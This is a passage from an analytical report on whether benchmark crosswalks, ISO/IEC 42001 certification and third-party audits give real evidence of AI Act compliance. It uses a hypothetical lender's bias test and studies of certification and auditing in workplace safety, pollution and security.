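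Many clauses don't say how good a result has to be. Article 15 of the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and leaves the provider to declare the level and the metric, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The lender could truthfully declare an accuracy of 81%, the share of correct decisions across all 10,000 applicants. In group B, the model is right 61% of the time, barely better than the 60% it would get by approving everyone. Article 13 requires providers to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate".

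People need a different level of accuracy from a tumour detector than from a tool that sorts job applications, so a single number in the law wouldn't solve this. The EU therefore leaves the detail to harmonised standards and benchmarks. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) reports that both were still in development in April. Until they are finished, each provider sets its own accuracy threshold and judges whether its system meets it.

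Even a clear pass mark is of little use if a bad result doesn't change what anyone does. The VERA dashboard combines four scores into a gauge from 0 to 100, with cyber resilience weighted at 35%, toxicity at 25%, and privacy and robustness at 20% each. In the reported runs, every model scored 1.000 for robustness because a simple fallback check replaced the proper test, which needs data that the bank's setup doesn't provide. Together with the identical privacy scores, this gave every model 34.6 points before the dashboard measured anything about it. The gauge changes colour at 40 and 70, so a model that scored zero for cyber resilience would need only 0.22 for toxicity to reach the middle band, where all four models ended up. Quériaux and colleagues describe the gauge as a guide to the detailed results, not a verdict, and the dashboard marks the fallback check in its own row. But a manager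 who approves a model based on the gauge could still miss a very bad security score.

One remedy is to make the software's release depend on the result. In the pipeline described in *Building the ethical AI framework of the future*, a model that misses a threshold can't move to the next stage, though the paper leaves it to a later study to test whether these gates work. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a machine-readable file of rules for an AI agent and a program that checks whether the file is complete. The program rejects any file without at least one critical metric whose breach triggers an audit or an escalation. The lender could satisfy that rule by naming an approval ratio below 0.8 as its critical metric, but the model in the example would never trigger it.

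Mavračić's program also requires the file to list at least one link to each framework it covers, an even weaker condition than full row coverage.

The remaining problem is that one method can fill many rows. The lender's approval ratio appears beside three clauses, so anyone counting filled rows would count it as three pieces of evidence. If an auditor finds that the ratio is the wrong measure, all three rows lose their support. The VERA dashboard uses the same synthetic bank documents for its scores on privacy, copyright and data adequacy. If those documents differed from the bank's real ones, all three scores would be unreliable.

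### How COMPL-AI turned the AI Act into tests

The categories in the VERA dashboard come from COMPL-AI, the best-known attempt to connect the AI Act to benchmarks. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) started from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, such as transparency and fairness. They translated the articles that bear on each principle into 18 technical requirements for a language model, and found published benchmarks for 12 of them. The table shows the results for seven legal provisions when they ran the benchmarks on 12 models. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

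| Subject in the Act | COMPL-AI's test | Result for the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Examining data sets for bias (Article 10) | Toxicity of the training text, and the sentiment of words near terms for sensitive groups | Not run, because the training data were not available |
| Avoiding discrimination (Article 10 and Annex IV) | Whether guesses about people's income depend on their sex, and whether recommendations differ between groups | 0.37 to 0.63 |
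| Protecting personal data (Article 2) | Attempts to draw private details, such as email addresses, out of the model | About 1 for every model |
| Letting users interpret the output (Articles 13 and 14) | How well the model's confidence matches its accuracy | 0.61 to 0.98 (11 models) |
| Marking text as machine-made (Article 50) | Detection of a hidden watermark | 0 for every model |
| Information that helps explain the output (Article 13) | None | None |
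| Whether people can correct or reverse an outcome (Article 7) | None | None |

The first row shows how much the type of system matters. Counting toxic sentences is a reasonable first check for bias in text from the internet, but the lender's training data consist of incomes, debts and repayment records, with no sentences to count. Guldimann and colleagues designed the suite for language models, so the mismatch is not their error. But a compliance officer who copied their row for Article 10 into the lender's crosswalk would pair the clause with a published method that cannot be run on the lender's data.

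In the row on interpretation, the test measures only calibration, which is one part of the subject. If a model is 70% confident in a set of answers and 70% of them are right, its confidence is well calibrated, and a user can tell how far to trust it. But calibration does not explain why a lender refused an applicant. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out other aspects of interpretability.

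The principle of human agency and oversight has no test. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that it imposes no technical requirements on the underlying model, because oversight depends on the surrounding system and the people who run it. They are largely right, since a benchmark can't show whether a loan officer has the time and authority to overrule a score. A company could therefore run every test in the suite and still have no evidence on one of the six principles.

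Among the tests that distinguished between the models, scores were lowest for fairness. Smaller models were less robust to changes such as spelling errors, and every model did well at avoiding toxic text. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores no longer describe what companies are deploying, but the VERA dashboard still uses the mapping in 2026.

Guldimann and colleagues describe the two tests behind the near-perfect results, one for memorised personal details and one for copyright, as "largely ineffective". They had no access to most of the models' training data, so they checked whether the models had memorised personal details from the Pile, a public collection of text. A model could have memorised thousands of other people's details and still score a perfect 1. The copyright test has a similar weakness because it checks only for a limited set of well-known books.

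The two tests still count towards the overall score. GPT-4 Turbo came first with 0.84, the average of its scores for five principles. Without its 1.00 for privacy and data governance, that average would fall to 0.80. Averaging also fits poorly with the law. Guldimann and colleagues weight the parts equally because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. But a provider has to meet every requirement that applies to it, so a high score for avoiding toxic text doesn't make up for a missing watermark. The researchers do say that nobody can turn the scores into findings of compliance until standards set out what counts as passing.

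COMPL-AI also uses the same toxicity detector to score a model's training data and its answers. If the detector missed insults in a particular dialect, both the data and the answers would look less toxic than they were, and the agreement between the two scores would be falsely reassuring. INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute that helped develop COMPL-AI, has invited other researchers to refine the mapping and add benchmarks, which could reduce the dependence on a single detector.

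Quériaux and colleagues put the results on a dashboard to make them easier to read, then tested whether readers understood them better. Ten employees answered six questions about an evaluation using the raw files and six matching questions using the dashboard. They got 27 of 60 right with the files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard. They did worse with the dashboard only on the question about coverage, which asked how many benchmarks had run. Seven got it right with the files, which list each benchmark on its own line, but only three did with the dashboard, which groups benchmarks by requirement.

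A difference that small could be due to chance, and nine of the ten were AI researchers, not the compliance staff the bank built the dashboard for. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it applies to crosswalks too. A table that groups tests under legal headings makes it easier to find the result for a heading but harder to see how little testing supports it.

### Sorting benchmark questions by the EU's list of risks

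The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. For the most powerful ones, the EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers can assess systemic risks, meaning risks of severe harm across the whole EU. The code lists 13 capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and 9 propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as discriminating. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well popular benchmarks cover this list.

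Prandi and colleagues chose six benchmarks with a total of 194,955 questions. Five came from a review of what OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report about their models, and the sixth was a newer set of expert-level questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities that each one tests. The researchers then gave the same task to three language models and used the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label all the questions. Its agreement with the experts was strong, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

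| Capability or propensity in the EU's list | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Processing several media, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
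| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The large numbers in the table deserve as much suspicion as the zeros. Most of the questions on hallucination come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. Most of the questions on processing several media are in plain text and only describe something visual, such as a geometry diagram. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human intent ask about ethical theories, as in a philosophy exam, and a model could answer them all correctly and still ignore its user's wishes.

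One benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96.4% of the questions on bias. It gives a model an ambiguous situation and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. Prandi and colleagues consider it a good test but a narrow one, covering nine protected characteristics from a mostly Western perspective. If developers trained their models specifically to do well on BBQ, nearly all the evidence on bias in this collection would lose its value.

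Prandi and colleagues also grouped the capabilities and propensities under four systemic risks, and their figures make coverage look greater than the questions support. They put the coverage of harmful manipulation at 88.2%, based on 171,846 questions, but only 642 of these test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Nearly all the rest concern hallucination and bias, and a model's ability to get facts right is very weak evidence of whether it could manipulate someone. The total also counts some questions more than once, because a question can have several labels. For loss of control, they report coverage of 0.4%, and even that is too high, since 813 of the 844 questions are the ones on misalignment.

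The zeros in Prandi and colleagues' study show what a handful of general benchmarks lack, but we can't conclude from them that nobody tests for these dangers. The researchers left out coding and mathematics benchmarks as having little direct relevance to safety, although a coding test could provide some evidence of a model's ability to carry out AI research. They also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluation, even though their own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic use it. Developers commission further specialised tests, often confidentially, from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

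The agreement with experts is also less reassuring for rare subjects. The whole collection has only 31 questions on cyberattacks, so a sample of 597 would probably contain none, and the experts' labels can't show how well the language model recognises such questions. The model may have missed some, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the main finding that general benchmarks rarely test the capabilities behind the worst risks.

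### Whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to

The lender's approval ratio has what psychologists have long called low construct validity. A test has construct validity if its results are good evidence about something nobody can observe directly, such as a person's intelligence or a model's harmlessness. The ratio is poor evidence about discrimination because it can stay at 0.90 while wrongful refusals in group B range from moderate to nearly universal.

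Bean and colleagues reviewed the construct validity of language model benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from recent years and none later than 2024. A keyword search, screening by a language model and a manual check left 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered the same questions about each paper and found at least one weakness in almost every one.

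| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Of those definitions, the share that experts dispute | 47.8% |
| Papers that offer evidence for the benchmark's validity | 53.4% |
| Papers that use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
| Benchmarks that use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Disputed definitions are common in alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. One benchmark for it might count insults and another dangerous instructions, and a mapper could put either beside a clause on safety. "Bias" has the same problem in the lender's case, where it can reasonably be defined by the approval ratio or by the rate of wrongful refusals, and the two definitions lead to opposite conclusions.

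The lack of statistics matters whenever a company compares a score with a pass mark. Suppose the lender had tested its model on only 100 applicants from group B and found an approval rate of 45%. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 35% to 55%. Even if group A's rate of 50% were exact, the ratio could then be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.10, so the lender couldn't tell whether its model had passed.

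Another difficulty is that public test questions can end up in a model's training data. Models do markedly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, probably because they had already seen some of the published ones. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are more doubtful about using it to test logical reasoning in general. Someone building a crosswalk is tempted to stretch a test in this way, because they have to connect a narrow test to a broadly worded clause.

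The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which may matter most for compliance. Most papers had only one expert reviewer. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.52. The exact percentages therefore depend partly on who reviewed each paper, but this is unlikely to account for a figure as low as 16%.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), one successor, tries to measure validity directly with two long-established checks. Models that do well on one benchmark should tend to do well on others that measure the same ability (convergent validity), and their scores should be less closely related to scores on benchmarks for different abilities (discriminant validity). The second check is especially useful for safety, since Prandi and colleagues cite research suggesting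 that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect a model's general ability. If a fairness benchmark mostly ranked models by general ability, a company could improve its score by switching to a bigger model without making its system any fairer.

The lender could run the same kind of check by calculating both the approval ratio and the ratio for creditworthy applicants for a few dozen past versions of its model. If the two rarely rose and fell together, the lender would know that it couldn't substitute the approval ratio, which is easier to calculate, for the other.

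### Is an imperfect test better than no test?

People who build these tests can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that the alternative is often no measurement. The approval ratio may be crude, but it would catch a model that approved 50% of group A and 30% of group B. A lender that waited for a perfect definition of bias would miss that gap in the meantime.

A test with a number can also be challenged. Anyone who thinks a threshold is too low can propose another, which is impossible when a company writes only that it has taken appropriate measures. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act into 43 criteria that a program can check, and states every threshold openly. It includes eight measures of fairness for text generators, which it calls "a floor on checkability, not a ceiling," and acknowledges that they will miss other kinds of bias. The criteria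 have been tested only in a small trial on two systems, and a system that fails them has failed under one reading of the law.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) describes a method that preserves more of each legal requirement. It splits the requirement into smaller ones before choosing how to verify them, and it includes organisational checks as well as technical tests. A lender applying this method to Article 10(2)(f) would have to list the training, validation and testing data separately, and would quickly notice that its approval ratio was not a check on any of them.

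The defence is weaker when an imperfect test replaces a better one. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines tools that tell companies which parts of the Act apply to them, and warns that a tool that omits a subject such as data governance may steer users away from the safeguards the law is meant to trigger. A passing score can have the same effect. If the lender's row for Article 10 were blank, somebody would probably ask about it before launch. Once the row shows 0.90, the data scientists can move on to the next clause, and it becomes harder to justify asking for money to study refused applicants.

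Much therefore depends on what a company claims the test shows. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), a paper on bias in job matching, similarly says that catalogues of AI assessment questions help a company organise its tests but don't establish compliance. The lender's entry would be true and useful if it read "approval rates differ by 10%", but misleading if it read "examined for bias".

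The lender could also have found the problem easily from its own loan records, without knowing anything about the people it refused. In those records, 4% of loans to group A had gone bad, compared with 27% of loans to group B. If the model were equally good at judging both groups, and each had the same share of creditworthy applicants, the two figures should be close. The gap would give the data scientists a strong reason to find out how many creditworthy applicants the model was turning away, though it doesn't prove discrimination, since group B might really be riskier.

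## Do certification and audits reduce harm?

No published study appears to show that organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001, or aligned with the NIST framework, do less harm with their AI systems than other organisations. The closest evidence is about other benefits. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring AI risks, cites two studies of organisations that had implemented ISO/IEC 42001, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, which reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. These gains can occur without any reduction in harm. For example, a certified lender's reputation can improve while it rejects as many creditworthy applicants as before, because the public doesn't see its error rate.

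A proper study would currently be difficult. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, so hardly any organisation has held a certificate for a full three-year term. Researchers would also have to count harms in the same way at certified and uncertified organisations. US employers report workplace injuries to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but nobody keeps a comparable count of wrongful loan refusals. Certification auditors don't supply the missing data either, because they examine an organisation's processes. Both *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) and *CEDAR-42001* (2026) stress that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not certify the safety of any particular system.

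Researchers have studied certification in workplace safety, pollution control and information security for much longer than in AI. Their results are the best available guide to what AI certification might achieve, though some apply to AI better than others.

### Two ways for a policy to fail

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed research on "decoupling", in which an organisation's formal policies become disconnected from what it does or achieves. They distinguish two kinds. In a policy–practice gap, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In a means–ends gap, it carries out the policy, but doing so does little to achieve the policy's purpose.

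The lender from the earlier example would have a policy–practice gap if its policy required a bias test before each release but staff skipped the test when they were busy. It would have a means–ends gap if staff ran the test every time but only compared approval rates, because the lender could still refuse 45% of the creditworthy applicants in group B.

An auditor can often find a policy–practice gap by asking for records. A means–ends gap is harder to spot because the records exist and are accurate. Bromley and Powell consider means–ends gaps more common and more consequential. They write that an organisation that continues to monitor activities with an unclear connection to its goals becomes more complex internally, constantly reforms itself, and often diverts resources from its main work. For example, a lender might respond to every complaint about bias by adding another review committee,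 without finding out which applicants its model wrongly refuses.

If certified firms turn out to be no safer than others, the reason could be that staff don't follow the required practices or that the practices don't work. Stricter audits could help with the first problem, but with the second they would only confirm that staff are following ineffective practices.

### Fewer injuries at certified workplaces

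The most encouraging evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, an occupational health and safety management standard that formed the basis for ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires processes and procedures but doesn't set a level of performance. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data for individual US workplaces. It estimates that certification reduced total injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restriction by 24%.

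Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, so simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces would have exaggerated the benefit. To address this, Viswanathan and colleagues first used propensity score matching, which pairs each certified workplace with an uncertified one that was about as likely to become certified, judging by its recorded characteristics. They then compared how the two groups changed over time, using difference-in-differences. The comparison covered several years before and after certification, according to *Prioritizing people*, a report on the research by BSI, a certification body.

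Some invented numbers show how the second step works.

| | Cases before | Cases after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified workplaces | 50 | 36 | −14 |
| Matched uncertified workplaces | 50 | 45 | −5 |

Injuries at the certified workplaces fell by 28%, from 50 to 36. But injuries also fell at the uncertified ones, perhaps because the whole industry had bought safer machines. Without certification, the certified workplaces would presumably have had 45 injuries, and 36 is 20% fewer than that.

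This method removes differences between the groups that stay constant, but not those that arise at the time of certification. A company might hire a new safety director who applies for the certificate and also replaces the most dangerous equipment. The estimated effect of certification would then include the effect of the new equipment. Employers also supply the injury counts, so a certified employer that wants to look safe might underreport injuries, although better record-keeping could raise the reported count.

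In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock exchanges and also found that safety performance improved more after certification than would otherwise be expected. Sales growth, productivity and profitability improved too. The gains were larger at firms with more complex operations and more tightly interdependent parts. This is a hopeful sign for AI because many companies build AI systems from data, models and software supplied by different teams.

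Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that the certificate is a credible sign of above-average safety. Whether certification made a supplier safer or safer suppliers chose certification doesn't much matter to a buyer, because the supplier is safer either way. But the difference is very important to a government that wants to make certification compulsory. Once every firm must have the certificate, it no longer distinguishes the careful ones, and any benefit has to come from certification making firms safer. The same could happen with ISO/IEC 42001 if careful AI developers adopt it first and procurement rules later push everyone else to follow.

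The 20% figure itself probably doesn't carry over to AI. An employer usually finds out when a worker is hurt and bears part of the cost in lost working time. It also has well-tested remedies, such as machine guards. A lender rarely learns that it has refused a creditworthy applicant, so a means–ends gap is more likely in AI than in workplace safety.

### Certified plants and clean-air rules

Pollution is closer to AI in one respect, because it mostly harms people outside the organisation. To be certified to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, a plant reviews its environmental practices, draws up a plan, assigns responsibilities and prepares to correct problems. It has to commit to obeying environmental law more often than before, but it does not have to show that it does.

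Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 US plants, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001. They calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each plant as out of compliance with clean-air rules. After adjusting for other factors, they estimated that certification reduced this share by about 7 percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year.

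In this study, plants with mixed compliance records were more likely to seek certification than the best or worst performers. The predicted probability of joining was 1.8% for plants that were out of compliance about half the time, and about 1% for plants that were always or never in compliance. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the plants with mixed records had the most to gain from a better reputation. Larger plants, plants that regulators inspected more often and plants with better-educated neighbours were also more likely to join.

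To allow for this, Potoski and Prakash used a two-step model. The first step estimates how likely each plant was to join, given its size, emissions, inspections, past compliance and surroundings. The second estimates the effect of certification on compliance, corrected for unmeasured factors that may influence both. Suppose plants that joined unexpectedly also tended to break the rules more than their records would predict. The model attributes both to an unmeasured factor, such as a recent change of management, so the extra violations don't lower the estimated effect of certification.

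The result depends heavily on this correction. Before adjustment, certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified plants 12.5%. Even that gap of only about one percentage point is uncertain, because the paper's summary statistics give 11.4% as the average for all the plants, which can't be right if the 96% that were uncertified averaged 12.5%.

The model also assumes that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash justify this by noting that US clean-air rules mostly specify equipment and procedures, not amounts of pollution. But a badly maintained plant could easily have both high emissions and more violations. They report that their results don't depend on this assumption, and several other types of model gave the same result. Without the assumption, though, the correction for hidden factors relies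 on the model's assumed statistical distribution, which nobody can check directly.

Time out of compliance is also an imperfect measure of harm, since a plant can break a reporting rule without releasing extra pollution. In a companion study, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared pollution emissions at more than 3,000 plants. The certified plants reduced their emissions more than the others, again after adjustments for past performance and for the decision to join.

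Other researchers have had less consistent results. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied toxic releases by US manufacturers of transport equipment. They conclude that encouraging certification might reduce on-site pollution at large firms, but small firms and off-site pollution may need other incentives or regulation. An earlier version of their paper, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, lists four studies that found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance.

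The distinction between on-site and off-site pollution has a parallel in AI. A lender might improve its in-house models, which its certificate covers, while buying more of its credit scores from an outside supplier. An evaluation of only the in-house models would then miss part of the harm.

Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if mandatory regulation were weaker. The plants they studied already faced detailed clean-air rules, backed by inspections and penalties, and certification helped them comply. Most AI systems in use today don't face comparable regulation. The EU's requirements for high-risk systems might create similar conditions once they apply.

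### Certified plants that barely implement the standard

One explanation for the mixed results is that certified firms put very different amounts of effort into implementing a standard. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, argue that some firms want the reputation a certificate brings and do only as much as they must to get it. They found that plants certified to ISO 14001 did not, as a whole, differ significantly from uncertified plants in environmental performance. Certified plants that had implemented the standard poorly did not differ significantly either, but those that had implemented it well performed better.

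This policy–practice gap within the certified group changes how we should read the averages. A 20% average reduction in injuries could mean that every certified workplace cut its injuries by 20%, or that half cut theirs by 40% and the other half didn't improve. Someone choosing between two certified suppliers couldn't tell from their certificates which half each belonged to.

Well-run plants may both implement standards properly and pollute less for other reasons, which is a common weakness in comparisons like Aravind and Christmann's. But if their finding reflects a real effect, an organisation gains little from certification unless it implements the standard properly.

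Customers can influence how much of that work gets done. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied ISO-certified firms in China and found that they chose how far to comply depending on what customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, what penalties they expected from customers and their own capabilities. A buyer of AI services who files a supplier's certificate without asking further questions may therefore be encouraging the supplier to do the minimum. Asking for the Statement of Applicability and recent test results takes little effort and gives the supplier a reason to do more.

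### Security problems that survive perfect compliance

Better implementation doesn't help if a standard requires the wrong things or leaves out important ones. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, looked for such defects in three US security standards by asking what security problems would remain if an organisation complied perfectly with each one.

| Standard | What it protects | Controls | Problems found | Rated high or extremely high risk |
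|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | Federal tax information | 309 | 81 | 15 |
| PCI DSS | Payment card data | 851 | 46 | 8 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | Computer systems behind the electric grid | 79 | 21 | 5 |

At least three researchers read each standard line by line and recorded problems independently. They dropped any problem they could not all agree on. They rated each problem's risk by how likely it was and how much damage it would do.

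Four people who worked with the standards then assessed 49 of the 148 problems. They confirmed 36 from their own experience or systems, called 10 plausible elsewhere and rejected 3. The confirmation rate of 73% doesn't apply to the whole list, because the researchers deliberately included more of the serious problems. The experts confirmed 35 of the 40 problems they assessed in the tax and payment card standards, but only 1 of 9 in the grid standard. The grid expert had helped write that family of standards, and said he could not judge one document in isolation because others in the family add protection.

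The tax standard sets out how to restore a system from backups after an attack, but it doesn't require technicians to check that the backups are clean. A technician could follow the procedure exactly and reinstall the attacker's software. The standard also requires an inventory of devices but doesn't require staff to compare it with a list of approved devices, so they could register an intruder's computer as one of their own.

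More than half of the 148 problems were processes that the standards didn't define in enough detail. For example, the payment card standard requires organisations to fix weaknesses found in a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, without setting a deadline or specifying who is responsible. A professional assessor told the researchers that organisations often put off the repairs, then assign one or two people to finish them in the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Such an organisation is compliant when the auditor arrives, even though attackers could have used weaknesses it knew about for much of the year.

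AI standards are likely to have more defects of this kind. ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit both hospitals and games studios, so it reasonably lets companies decide much of what they log and how they test. As a result, two auditors could agree that a company is fully compliant without knowing whether its logs would be useful after an accident. Even the grid standard, which does specify how long to keep security logs, requires only 90 days, while skilled attackers can remain undetected for years.

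A few of the rules made security worse. The tax standard required people to change their passwords regularly, although research had shown that this encourages them to write the new ones down near their desks. The payment card standard required assessors to do certain extra checks only if an organisation used automated monitoring, so an organisation could avoid the checks by not using it. ISO/IEC 42001 could create a similar incentive, since an auditor won't test how well a control works if the company has justified leaving it out.

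All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, although NIST has insisted that such programmes were never meant to be used this way. Preparing for these audits takes a lot of work. One organisation in the study assigned 10% of its workforce exclusively to compliance. At New York City's cybersecurity agency, the compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for a visit by three auditors. Some of that time must have gone into fixing real problems, but the effort also resembles the diversion of resources that Bromley and Powell describe.

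Stevens and colleagues did not count breaches or compare compliant organisations with others, so we can't tell from their study whether the three standards reduce harm overall. The standards may well prevent many attacks and still leave these openings. In one case, auditors certified the retailer Target as compliant with the payment card standard in September 2013, and it suffered a large data breach that November.

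The experts' objections also show how organisations close the gaps. New York City's agency rejected two of the problems because it already went beyond the tax standard, for example by encrypting entire tax records. An organisation that did only what the standard lists would not have that protection. The researchers tried to report their findings, with mixed success. The body behind the payment card standard changed one of the rules they had criticised in the next version of the standard. The tax agency sent only automated replies to their nine attempts over three months.

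### When the audited company chooses the auditor

An organisation can also mislead its auditor. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. A patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

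In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that, under the medical device rules then in force, notified bodies, which certify devices, had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine manufacturers' business records. If a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. But a certifier that sees only what a manufacturer has prepared may never find such evidence. An AI provider could similarly show its auditor a carefully tested version of a model and sell another.

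Auditors may also have reasons not to look closely. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike them off for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The fee averaged about 24,000 rupees, often less than the cost of taking the readings properly.

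The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
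- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The results for airborne particles show how the auditors had been reporting.

| Share of readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
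| Measured by the independent engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, while the engineers found 59% above it. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up readings low enough to comply but not so low that they looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%.

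Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so more honest firms joining the new scheme can't fully explain the improvement. How the firms were hired and paid had a large effect on what they reported.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants under the reformed system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones. This is unusually good evidence on audits because plants were assigned to the new system at random and the researchers measured pollution as well as examining the paperwork.

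However, the experiment compares two kinds of audit and does not compare audited plants with unaudited ones. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each change contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For instance, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks.

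The regulator was also willing to act on what it learned. In the year before the study, it had ordered the water or electricity cut off at about a tenth of the sampled plants. Honest reports would probably have had less effect if the regulator had not used them to punish plants.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic weakness as the old system in Gujarat, because the company that wants the certificate hires the certifier. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city has enforced since July 2023, shares this weakness. An employer that uses such a tool must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the results, but the employer or the tool's vendor pays the auditor. The employer also decides whether its tool plays a large enough part in hiring to fall under the law, so an employer that hasn't published an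 audit isn't necessarily breaking the law.

AI regulators could copy much of the Gujarat reform by assigning auditors, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of the tests on the same version of a system. But repeat checks work well for smoke because everyone agrees on what to measure and how. The New York audits mainly compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and the law sets no minimum that a tool must reach. A second auditor would catch an employer or vendor that had invented its figures. But if the lender's approval ratio went through the same process, the second auditor would get the same passing result as the first, and the wrongful refusals would continue.

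## How can an auditor tell a working control from a paper one?

An auditor certifying the lender under ISO/IEC 42001 would have to follow two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1, from 2015, covers the certification of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July, adds requirements for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from the Indian board that accredits certifiers, lists most of the clauses of both. The form is a kind of crosswalk in which a certifier enters the number of its own relevant procedure beside each clause, and the board's assessors mark "yes" or "no" for compliance.

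### What certification auditors have to examine

A first certification audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the documents that describe the management system and plan the rest of their work. In stage 2, they check whether the company has put the system into effect and follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They have to interview people, observe activities, and review documents and records.

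ISO/IEC 42006 sets three objectives for the audit: to determine whether the management system is effective, to make sure the company has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for, and to determine whether it has achieved the objectives it set for the system. Meeting these objectives requires more than checking paperwork. If the lender's policy requires a bias test before each release and nobody can produce the results, the auditors should discover this and record a nonconformity.

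The rules are weaker when staff follow a poor policy faithfully. Auditors must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement. If the lender's policy requires only an approval ratio above 0.8, its model complies, even if the auditors notice how many creditworthy applicants it refuses. They could still argue that the risk assessment was inadequate, but that is harder to prove than a missing test result. They also cannot simply appeal to discrimination law, because a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

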